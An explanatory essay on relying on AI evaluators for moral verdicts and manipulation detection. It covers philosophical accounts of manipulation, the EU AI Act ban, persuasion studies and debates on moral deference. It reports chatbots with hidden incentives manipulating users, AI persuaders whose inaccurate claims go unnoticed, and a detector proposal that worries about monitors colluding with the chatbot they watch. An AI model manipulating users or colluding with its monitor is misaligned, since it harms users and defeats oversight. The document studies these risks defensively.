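# Relying on AI systems instead of human institutions for moral judgement and the detection of manipulation

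## What is handed over when an AI system judges conduct or flags manipulation

Societies have long relied on courts, regulators, ethics committees, editors and review teams to decide whether someone behaved acceptably and whether one party manipulated another. AI systems now do part of this work. An AI evaluator is an AI system that outputs a moral verdict or a finding that something is manipulative. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text to produce text.

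On a social media platform, an AI evaluator reads each post that users report, compares it with the platform's conduct rules, and removes it or leaves it up. In another case, a shopper asks a company's chatbot whether mental health apps do any good. The company has given the chatbot hidden instructions to favour paid plans. A different AI evaluator, which the shopper has installed in their browser, reads the conversation and warns them that the chatbot is manipulating them. The shopper's question is one of those used in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 1,035 people sought everyday advice from an AI assistant that, in some conditions, had a hidden incentive of this sort.

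### Judging conduct and detecting manipulation

The platform's system performs moral evaluation, meaning that it judges whether conduct is acceptable, even when it is applying house rules. A rule against "harassment" leaves a lot open to interpretation, so deciding that a particular joke breaks it involves a moral judgement.

The browser tool's task has more steps. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Shen and colleagues built their taxonomy on the same division. They first identify manipulation by how far the influence is concealed, which emotional or cognitive weakness it exploits, and whether someone has tailored it to the individual. They then assess whether it is wrong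 by considering whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is, and whether the user can undo the resulting action.

In ordinary speech "manipulation" is an accusation, so a shopper who sees the warning will read it as a moral verdict, even if the tool is meant only to identify a type of influence. Some philosophers want to keep the description separate from the verdict. Allen Wood argued in 2014 that words like "manipulation" are more useful in moral argument when they refer to objective facts, which people can then give as grounds for condemning something. Most philosophers agree with him at least that "wrongful influence" is a poor definition of manipulation.

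Whether identifying manipulation also settles that it is wrong remains an open question, and research groups have built different answers into their tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. It distinguishes process harm, which occurs whenever someone deliberately gets around another person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt works and the change goes against the person's interests. Shen and colleagues allow for hidden incentives that are prosocial. Suppose a chatbot has secret instructions to steer shoppers toward the cheapest option, and does so by playing on their fear of debt. This is already a harm under the DeepMind definition, while Shen and colleagues' scheme leaves open whether it is wrong. Detectors built on the two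 schemes could therefore label the same conversation differently even if they detected the same facts.

Once an act has been identified as manipulation, someone still has to judge whether it was wrong. Noggle describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many would say that the friend acted rightly on balance, though it would have been better to find another way. One common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that something always counts against it but other considerations can outweigh it. A weaker view holds that it is only presumptively wrong, so that in some settings, such as a bluff in a card game, nothing counts against it at all. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts much everyday tact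 as manipulation.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation opens with ten ways someone might try to change another person's mind after honest reasons have failed. They include exaggerating, nagging, making the person feel guilty, making them doubt their own judgement, and threatening to withdraw friendship. People call all of these manipulation, but no definition that philosophers have proposed covers the whole list without trouble.

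Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that, as popular legend has it, changed what people bought without any deliberation on their part. Taken that strictly, the account excludes all of Irving's tactics, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offered a more usable version. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of how it works and could not easily become aware. This definition fits the sales chatbot well, because the shopper has no way of seeing the company's instructions. However, it is a poor fit for nagging, since a parent whose teenager has asked for a new phone every evening for a month knows exactly what the teenager is doing.

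A broader definition of manipulation that counts any non-rational influence would also cover graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to an interview.

On the trickery account, which Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by inducing a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, or attention to something irrelevant. Iago's treatment of Othello is an example. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, describes this as the most influential account and says it escapes counterexamples that defeat several rivals, but goes on to criticise it. The account has difficulty explaining emotional blackmail and peer pressure. If Irving truthfully tells Tonya that he will sulk for a week, she believes nothing false and may feel nothing inappropriate. Supporters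 also disagree about whose standards matter. Some say the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others say it must really be faulty. This disagreement matters a great deal for chatbots, because it is far from clear that they regard anything as faulty.

Pressure accounts start from those leftover cases. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a patient who takes a drug without being convinced of its merits, because the doctor would otherwise be upset. The doctor has neither forced nor persuaded the patient. On this view, manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. The account explains nagging but not Iago, who misdirects Othello without pressuring him. Most of its proponents accept this and claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

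Manipulation can be defined as trickery or pressure, but that definition does not explain why both deserve the same name. Noggle has recently proposed that each works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces a choice against one's own better judgement. Cohen, like Felicia Ackerman before him, doubts that manipulation has a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats it as a matter of resemblance to clear cases, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, anyone who builds a detector with a yes-or-no output has to choose where to draw the line, because the concept does not determine it.

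AI systems make it harder to say whether manipulation requires intent. Software that tests thousands of messages and keeps whichever ones sell may end up with messages that anyone would call manipulative if a salesperson had written them, even though nobody meant to mislead. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of intent, while others would say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that influence is manipulative when the influencer is careless about whether the method reveals any real reasons to the target. One could also ask whether the designers took enough care to prevent such messages. A detector that reads only the transcript can apply only some of these tests.

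An AI system may also mistake a foolish purchase for evidence of manipulation. Sarah Skwire objected to this inference in 2015, in discussing a book on deceptive marketing by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She thought they had called practices manipulative because poorer consumers made choices that the two economists would not have made. A browser tool meant to protect its users would insult them if it learned to make the same inference.

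### The legal test in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers cannot wait for philosophers to agree. The European Union's AI Act, which the Council of the European Union (2024) adopted together with the European Parliament, bans one form of manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), whose wording artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, breaks down into six elements:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
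2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The objective, or simply the effect, is to distort materially how a person or group behaves.
4. The distortion comes about because the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
5. As a result they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
6. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

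The second element was broadened during the negotiations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission first proposed to cover only subliminal techniques, and Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The 2023 draft in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's overview, already required significant harm, and the final Act kept that requirement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* therefore discuss the provision under the heading of harmful manipulation.

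The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as applying even when no one intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" might suggest otherwise. The third element supports that reading, since an effect is enough. The law therefore differs from philosophical accounts that make intent essential. The Forum also says the provision targets influence that the individual does not notice, which is close to the view of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum.

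A shopper who buys an app subscription they did not need has probably not suffered significant harm, and the browser tool can be right to warn about a chatbot that breaks no law. If the same techniques led someone to put their savings into a high-risk investment, the sixth element, significant harm, might well be met. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold than the Act does, partly because experimenters cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers. The fifth element creates a different problem for an AI evaluator, because a chat log does not contain what the person would otherwise have decided. Somebody has to find that out by asking, or by comparing many people.

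A finding under Article 5 can also lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act. No safeguard or consent makes a prohibited practice lawful. A company facing such a fine would want the finding to rest on much more than a label reading "manipulative".

### What institutions supply besides the verdict

A human institution here means a standing body of people that follows rules, records its reasons and lets others challenge its decisions. The paper *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) lists purpose, hierarchy, iterability, transparency and accountability as defining traits of institutions.

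Someone whose message has been flagged first wants a reason, including which rule the message broke and which words broke it. Courts put their reasons on record, and public authorities often have a legal duty to do the same. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an article on administrative decisions, describes when LLM-generated reasons can satisfy that duty and stresses human oversight. An LLM will produce a fluent justification on request, but it takes further work to establish that the justification gives the considerations that actually produced the decision.

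The person who wrote the post may also know something the evaluator does not. The slur may have been a quotation, or the threat a song lyric that everyone in the group would recognise. A hearing lets the person raise such facts before the decision. An AI evaluator that receives only the text of the post has no equivalent unless someone builds one. If the decision is still wrong, an appeal takes it to a different person with the authority to reverse it. Running the same model on the same post again is not an appeal, because whatever misled it the first time is still there.

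A tribunal's decisions can set precedents. When a tribunal decides that quoting a slur to criticise it is allowed, later authors can rely on that decision, and later tribunals have to follow it or explain why not. An AI evaluator may treat similar posts alike for years without anyone being able to point to the decision that settled the matter.

Human institutions also have office-holders, named people who take decisions and can be made to defend them. US officials in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used ChatGPT in a review that ended with the cancellation of grants, and the government later tried to distance itself from the chatbot's output. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* reports that the court rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The court could trace the decision to people because the exchange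 with ChatGPT had survived and was unusually blunt.

Finally, institutions can change their rules. If a rule keeps requiring a review team to remove posts in which victims describe their abuse, the team can conclude that the rule is bad, and the people above them can rewrite it. An AI evaluator might well identify the same problem, but it has no authority to act on it.

Many human institutions perform these functions badly. Human review at a platform, for example, can end in a form letter, with no reasons given and no hearing. People can also build some of these functions around an AI evaluator, by adding a human appeal panel, for instance, or a public log of decisions. So what a society hands over depends on the procedures around the AI system as well as on the system itself.

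### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI evaluator's output settle a question that a person or institution would otherwise settle. It comes in degrees. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) catalogues the roles that designers give LLMs in human decision-making and finds that the choice of role can alter both the model's output and the final decision. A model may therefore judge the same case differently when it gives a second opinion than when it gives the ruling.

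The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, sorts uses of LLMs by how much judgement the user hands over and how much epistemic control the user keeps, meaning control over the knowledge on which the decision rests. He examines prompts and workflows to assess both, since uses that look alike on the screen can differ greatly in these respects. His cases are automated grading and the termination of contracts by a public authority, but the same questions can also be asked about moral verdicts and manipulation warnings.

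| Everyday use | Judgement handed over | Control over the underlying knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Someone unsure whether to report a colleague asks a chatbot for considerations on both sides | Little | High: they know the workplace and can check each point |
| Someone describes a quarrel, asks "Was I wrong?" and takes the answer as final | Nearly all | Mixed: they know the facts, but not what standard the chatbot applied |
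| A browser tool warns a shopper that a sales chatbot is manipulating them | The finding, though not the purchase | Low with a bare warning, higher if the tool quotes the sentence and names the tactic |
| A platform's AI evaluator removes a post and nobody looks at it | All | Very low for the post's author; the platform's staff could look but do not |

The first two uses take place in the same chat window but differ in what the person does with the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real-world LLM use can disempower people, lists as one warning sign users asking an AI system whether they were wrong and treating its evaluation as authoritative over their own or other people's judgement. Knowing the facts of a quarrel does little to protect such a user, who also wrote the only account of it that the chatbot will see.

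If Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are right that manipulation is influence the target could not easily notice, the shopper who most needs the browser tool's warning is also badly placed to check it. The shopper still decides whether to buy, but does so by relying on one AI system's warning about another.

Mühlhoff considers LLM use defensible only as tool use, which requires people to keep control over the knowledge base, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Where those conditions are missing, he sees a risk of moral abdication. The first use in the table easily meets this standard, and the last one fails it. The standard itself is open to question, because requiring independent judgement leads to worse decisions wherever the machine would have judged better than the person.

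People take three positions on that loss. Some would rely on AI systems, arguing that an evaluator that judges more accurately and consistently than the available people should settle the question. Others would keep judgement with people and their institutions because they think a moral verdict needs someone who understands the reasons for it and can answer for it, even if a machine scores higher. A third group wants AI to advise by supplying facts, objections and warnings, while a person makes the decision.

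## The case for relying on AI systems

People who favour relying on AI evaluators argue that human judgement is flawed, that institutions never examine many cases, and that AI systems are themselves persuasive. Each argument combines empirical premises with moral premises that evidence alone could not overturn.

### The argument from human failing

1. People's moral judgements go wrong in predictable ways. (Empirical)
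2. The right moral judgement is the one that a fully informed and impartial observer would make. (Moral, since it is a claim about what rightness is)
3. A good AI evaluator comes closer to that observer than the people and institutions that now do the judging. (Empirical)
4. Whoever has to settle a moral question should follow the most reliable judge available. (Moral)
5. Therefore people should follow the AI evaluator.

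A donor may give £20 towards an operation for one named child and no more to an appeal that would pay for a hundred such operations. When two employees fiddle their expenses by the same amount, one may be warned and the other dismissed because they have different managers. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay against deferring to AI, states the opposing case fairly. It says that people neglect scale, favour identifiable victims over statistical ones, and discount future generations. Cosmos Institute grants that refusing to defer to algorithms would start to look like negligence if they coped better with such problems. The essay cites no studies of these failings, and evidence that people judge badly would not show that an AI system judges better.

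In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend developing artificial moral agents, meaning machines that make ethical judgements and act on them without real-time human input. One reason they discuss is that such machines could become better at morality than people, because they process information faster, apply the same standard every time and never tire. Their main opponents, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, object that calling a machine morally better presupposes moral realism, the view that moral facts exist regardless of what anyone thinks about them.

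Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a self-driving car that must either swerve into a tree, killing its occupant, or carry on and kill a child. A human driver would act on instinct, while the car's software could have time to weigh the moral considerations. They think it is better to weigh these considerations before making a life-and-death decision, and a person can agree with that without being a moral realist.

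### The ideal observer

The claim that right judgement is what a fully informed, impartial observer would judge comes from ideal observer theory, whose best-known modern version Roderick Firth published in 1952. On his account, to call an act wrong is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them all as vividly as if perceiving them. It has no stake in the outcome and no passions that favour one party, and it is consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of its knowledge because including them would make the definition circular, since "wrong" would then mean whatever someone who already knows what is wrong would reject.

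The idea predates Firth. Kawall, a philosopher who has tried to answer some objections to such theories, notes that many philosophers read David Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, and that R. M. Hare gave a similar role to a figure he called the archangel. Smith's version, the most modest, is the "impartial spectator", an imagined bystander who is well informed and has no personal stake. People build up this figure in their minds from long experience of judging others and being judged.

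In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe prefers Smith's spectator to Firth's observer, whose description Firth compared to "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe argues that if the observer is that far removed from human beings, it is unclear how anyone could find out its reactions, or why those reactions should bind or motivate us.

An AI system appears to solve the problem of access, since anyone can put a question to it. But it at best approximates the ideal observer, and a judge can come closer to the ideal in one respect without giving better verdicts. For example, a head teacher deciding whether to exclude a boy for hitting a classmate may be fond of the boy, and so not impartial, but also know that the classmate has bullied him for months. An AI evaluator given only the incident report has no favourites but may well reach a worse decision. LLMs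 draw on a great deal of general knowledge, but it is much less clear that they do anything comparable to vividly imagining what each person involved goes through.

Advocates of AI evaluators can reply that human institutions are often partial in ways that nobody inside them notices. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from a universal spectator, who can judge the standards themselves and counts everyone an action affects. In a slaveholding society, the first kind of spectator might treat every slaveholder fairly but ignore the slaves. A good AI evaluator would have to meet the universal standard, and an LLM may not, since it learns from the writings of the same societies whose blind spots it is supposed to correct.

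### From "would be right" to "should be obeyed"

If an AI evaluator did judge better, ideal observer theory would imply that its verdicts were more often right. But the theory only describes what makes a judgement correct. The argument that people should obey the evaluator also needs the moral premise that they should follow the most reliable judge available.

Formosa and Ryan support this premise by analogy with driving. They argue that if self-driving cars are much better drivers than we are, we should give up driving, and that we should likewise hand over some moral decisions to machines that make them better. They call it "morally perverse" to reject better decision-makers just so that we can keep making worse decisions ourselves. The analogy is strongest when a bad decision harms people other than those who made it. If a hospital committee misjudges the order of a queue and a patient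 waits too long for treatment, the patient gains nothing from the committee having made the decision itself.

Formosa and Ryan argue for delegating a decision fully to machines only when referring it to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise unsuitable. When there is time to think, as in choosing how to vote, they would have machines advise the people deciding.

Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a research organisation's list of proposals, provides a basis for a different argument, which rests on prior agreement. On many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour. People could therefore agree now to give those methods significant weight, much as two companies name an arbitrator in a contract before any dispute arises. After the verdicts, those who dislike them will have a motive to deny that the methods are reliable. Such an agreement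 would give people a reason to accept a verdict even when they doubted it. However, it would bind only those who had made it, and most users of a social media platform have agreed to its AI evaluator only by clicking through the terms of service.

Forethought also points out that developers can control what information an AI judge has seen, which is very hard to do with a person, and can then test it on questions whose answers it hasn't seen. A long record of success on such tests would be good evidence of reliability, at least on questions that have an agreed answer.

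### The argument from numbers

1. People and companies send far more messages than any institution could examine, and institutions reach many of the cases they do hear late. (Empirical)
2. Software can examine every message as it goes out. (Empirical)
3. Checking every case imperfectly prevents more wrongs than checking a few cases carefully. (Empirical)
4. Preventing those wrongs matters more than avoiding the extra mistaken verdicts that come with checking everything. (Moral)
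5. Therefore software should do the checking.

According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A reviewer who read one message a minute, eight hours a day for 220 days, could read about 106,000 in a year. Reviewing a billion messages would take roughly 9,500 such reviewers a full year, which might be too late for the election.

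This argument does not depend on AI evaluators being wiser than people, because a mediocre evaluator that looks at a message may catch something that an excellent tribunal never sees. Forethought adds that cheap AI labour could make investigations more thorough as well as more frequent, and so produce overwhelming evidence on questions that society now leaves unresolved. How far this holds depends on what detectors cost to run and how accurate they are.

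Even if software did the screening and people made the decisions, the work would still require a large staff. If software flagged 1% of a billion messages, an hour's hearing for each flag would occupy about 5,700 people for a year. Hearing only the appeals would take far fewer people, but it would protect only those who noticed the decision and had the energy to contest it.

The moral premise is the most open to objection. An evaluator that wrongly removed one message in a thousand would remove a million out of a billion, which is more mistakes than a tribunal could make in decades. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of message. Many people would accept it to stop fraudulent investment offers, but far fewer would accept it for political speech. Someone who thinks it is much worse for an authority to accuse a person wrongly than to fail to prevent a wrong will reject the argument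 even if every empirical premise is true.

### The argument from an unequal contest

1. AI systems now persuade people better than expert human persuaders do. (Empirical)
2. People on the receiving end cannot reliably tell when such a system is misleading them. (Empirical)
3. Human institutions act too slowly to protect them, while an AI detector could act during the conversation. (Empirical)
4. People deserve protection from influence that they can neither notice nor resist. (Moral)
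5. Therefore they should rely on AI detectors.

The best evidence that AI systems out-persuade experts comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted about it with either a human or one of several leading AI models without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

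| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved, relative to control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won even though the debaters included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Researchers then coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI's lead, measured separately within each experiment, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it, but the improvement in the debaters' own persuasiveness was too small to distinguish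 from chance.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person relative to the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

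The study also suggests that people have trouble noticing when a persuader's claims are inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. To find the inaccurate claims, the researchers used software that extracted each claim and checked it by searching the web. This gives some support to the idea that an automated tool could detect what the person in the conversation misses, though checking facts is only part of detecting manipulation.

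Persuasion is not the same as manipulation, however. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and much of that information may have been true and relevant. Still, the results show that a company or campaign that wanted to mislead people could use a more effective persuader than any it could have hired before. They show this only for text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But fading does not undo decisions people have already made, such as buying a subscription.

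Even if AI systems are formidable persuaders, AI detectors may not be the only protection against them. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests a much simpler one: limiting how much a sales or campaign chatbot may write and how quickly. A regulator could enforce such a rule without any AI evaluator. The limit would remove the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, though an ordinary user would still face the equivalent of a well-coached debating champion. Forethought suggests another rule, requiring AI systems that work for political campaigns to cite a source for every claim. Telling people that they are talking to an AI looks less promising, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

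### Davidson's proposal for narrow detectors

Tom Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, described how developers might build the detectors that this argument calls for. Researchers would first catalogue manipulative techniques. They would have a capable AI system, in a secure environment, try to convince people of statements that the researchers already knew to be true or false. Another AI system would study the conversations and describe the manipulative techniques in terms people could understand. Developers would then train narrow detectors to recognise those techniques, and people would check a random sample of the detectors' flags. Developers would repeat the process with each new generation of AI systems, so that the detectors could already recognise a technique by the time a chatbot in public use began using it.

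To help decide which persuasion techniques should count as suspect, Davidson distinguishes those that work almost as well for falsehoods as for truths from those that work much better for truths. Researchers can measure this difference without first agreeing on a definition of manipulation, but the measure will not always match what people mean by the word. A moving story about a single patient may raise as much money for a fraudulent charity as for an honest one, so a detector built on this principle might flag the honest charity's appeal too.

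Davidson wants the detectors to be narrow partly because a limited system is less able to collude with the chatbot it monitors. He wants the techniques to be understandable so that people can check the results. But random checks are better at finding common errors than rare ones. If one flag in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 100 flags has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong ones. The checkers would also have to sample conversations that the detector did not flag, to find any manipulation it missed.

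His post proposes research that he thought might bring large benefits or hardly any. Some techniques may work only in one setting, or be too complex for people to understand. Others cannot be detected in any single message, as when a chatbot consistently avoids saying anything good about a group it is meant to undermine. Finding this pattern requires comparing a very large number of the chatbot's answers, which software can do but a tribunal hearing individual complaints cannot. The catalogue could also leak. Roger Dearnaley, replying to the post, compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and said he could hardly think of anyone he would trust with the results.

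The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a more basic problem with Davidson's method, which starts from statements that researchers know to be true or false. Philosophy has no list of such statements that people can be very sure about, and people do not clearly understand which philosophical arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some deceptive tactics might also be specific to philosophy, and training on other topics would never reveal them.

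Davidson did not reply in the discussion, but Lukas Finnveden did. He shared the concern about philosophical topics, but saw proposals like Davidson's as a promising way to address it. He expected that developers would by default teach AI systems to imitate human reasoning about philosophy, which would at best make that reasoning faster. He thought one of the few ways to do better was to find habits of reasoning that work on questions where the answers are available, and apply them where they are not. He read Davidson's proposal as doing this for one habit, recognising how an argument can mislead. He added that people arguably gained their ability to do philosophy in this way, since evolution selected human minds for practical success. Dai accepted that such a transfer might help, but thought it plausible that philosophical reasoning partly involves a distinct kind of thinking that methods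 developed on empirical questions would fail to capture. Finnveden was still optimistic about the idea when he returned to it in Forethought's *Project ideas*.

Dai's objection applies only to some uses of a detector. When a sales chatbot claims that an app cures anxiety, researchers can check the claim and train a detector on similar examples. When a chatbot urges someone to move a dying parent into a care home, the dispute may be about what a child owes a parent, and researchers have no established answer to check against. Developers could test part of Finnveden's idea by training a detector on arguments about history and seeing whether it identifies bad arguments in economics. They could not score its performance on ethics in the same way. Ideal observer theory does not solve this problem, because it defines the right answers without providing a way to find them.

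## The case for keeping moral judgement with people and their institutions

Even if an AI evaluator were always right about morality, and everyone knew it, three objections to relying on it would remain. People who took their moral beliefs from the evaluator might not understand why those beliefs were true. The evaluator might lack the standing to tell anyone how to act. And if a government enforced its verdicts, citizens would have no part in the decisions they lived under and might not be able to follow the reasons for them.

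### Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined a phone app called Google Morals that answers moral questions. Someone who cannot decide whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs an animal's suffering could type in the question and get the answer. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral belief on the authority of another source without grasping the reasons for it. Howell thinks there is something wrong with it, although nobody minds when people depend on Google Maps to find a restaurant.

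Howell argues that relying on the app for moral judgement would be troubling even without doubts about its reliability or the motives of the company behind it. He gives the example of a man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. The man should probably believe it again. But if he has also forgotten his moral views, and learns that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt the view on that basis alone. This is so even though his former self had no motive to mislead him and was presumably as good a judge as he is now.

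Howell's criticism of the person who defers on moral questions is mild. He accepts that young children have to defer, that sociopaths often should, and that most people who would otherwise risk doing something wrong should too. He claims only that reaching the same belief without deferring would have been better.

Howell thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Someone who gives up fish because a biologist tells her that fish feel pain is deferring about a fact, which seems harmless. Someone else, whose parents want to know if they were good parents, may ask a priest whether to lie to them. He values both honesty and honouring his parents, and he wants help weighing the two. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, but he is most troubled by people who ask what to value in the first place.

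### Moral understanding

The user of Google Morals lacks an understanding of why an act is wrong. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes this understanding as six related abilities. Suppose a manager learns from the app that she should not read an employee's private messages. If she understands why, she can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer that reading the messages is wrong from the fact that they are private and the employee has not agreed, and she can infer that reason from the verdict. She can also make both inferences in similar cases, such as tracking the employee's phone at weekends. The app's bare answer gives her none of these abilities, which people acquire by practice.

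Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it lets people judge new cases correctly. That matters less if the manager always has a perfect app with her, since she can ask it about each new case. Hills's other reason, which the app doesn't weaken, is that an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action has no moral worth. Howell disagrees and argues that someone who learns from a priest that lying is wrong can afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, without thinking of the priest.

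Howell also doubts that understanding is the only thing people lack when they defer. He describes Urkel, who can explain and apply moral theory better than most people but has no moral intuitions. Urkel has to ask the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, but reasons faultlessly once he has the answer. Ursula has no theories and explains herself poorly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks, even though Urkel has nearly every ability on Hills's list and she lacks most of them.

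His explanation is that a belief acquired by deference tends to stay cut off from the rest of a person's character. Someone can accept from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera and have no wish to hear it. Similarly, a person could learn from Google Morals that strangers' basic needs matter as much as his own family's, and feel nothing when strangers go hungry. Hills replies that people can also be unmoved by moral beliefs they reach through their own intuition. Trusting a reliable source might be a first step, and the feelings and connections to other beliefs might come later.

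### Defences of deference

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that deferring on moral questions is no more problematic than deferring on anything else. Her evidence is the ordinary practice of taking advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more than Sara's. They may already know that his parents would be happy to pay, so the question is a moral one. They are unsure and would benefit from one of the answers, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. In another example, Susan cannot tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl at school or bullying her, and worries that she is making excuses for them.

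Sliwa thinks that these people are right to rely on someone else. The adviser may be less biased, or better at telling teasing from bullying. She compares this skill to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by seeing many of them. A doctor who doubts her own reading does well to ask a colleague.

She thinks the cases that make deference look bad are troubling for reasons other than the deference itself. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save the child. It is disturbing that he needs to ask, but since he does, the best thing he can do is phone the friend and believe the answer.

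The philosopher David Enoch also defended moral deference, in 2014, although *A plea for moral deference* quotes him as calling it "fishy". Deferring can be the right thing to do and still be a sign that something is missing. The risk to other people is a strong reason to defer anyway. If Susan insists on thinking the matter through herself and gets it wrong, the new girl suffers for it. Howell accepts that this kind of risk may almost always outweigh the value of working things out alone. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), points out that refusing to defer doesn't guarantee any gain in understanding, so a person who ignores reliable testimony may end up with neither the right answer nor the reasons for it.

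These replies leave a modest objection. It gives people a reason to want more than bare verdicts and to worry about someone who asks an AI evaluator about everything, but little reason to ignore an accurate evaluator when a mistake would hurt somebody else. The objection is also weaker against an evaluator that explains its verdicts, because Hills mainly targets verdicts given without reasons, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding.

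### Juries and ethics committees

If deferring on moral questions were generally wrong, much of ordinary civic life would be wrong too. People accept jury verdicts, and researchers accept ethics committees' decisions, often without knowing the reasons in detail.

Howell has an answer, because he distinguishes deferring in action from deferring in belief, and his complaint is about belief. When a committee refuses to approve a study on teenagers, the researcher must not run it, but she is free to think the committee was wrong. Someone who reads that a jury has convicted a man of fraud is mostly trusting the jurors about facts, such as what the man signed and what he knew at the time. Neither the researcher nor the reader has to adopt anyone else's moral belief.

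But this answer also applies to AI evaluators. When a platform removes a user's post, the user has to put up with the removal but can still believe the post was fine. So the objection from understanding applies mainly to private use, as when someone describes a quarrel to a chatbot, asks whether they were wrong and believes the answer.

A narrower version of the argument does apply to public use. When an ethics committee refuses a study, its members have argued about it, and one hopes that at least some of them understand why they refused it. If an AI evaluator replaces the committee, there may be nobody who understands the reasons for the refusal. An official who enforces such a verdict is then in the position of Hills's shopkeeper but, unlike the shopkeeper, is imposing something on other people.

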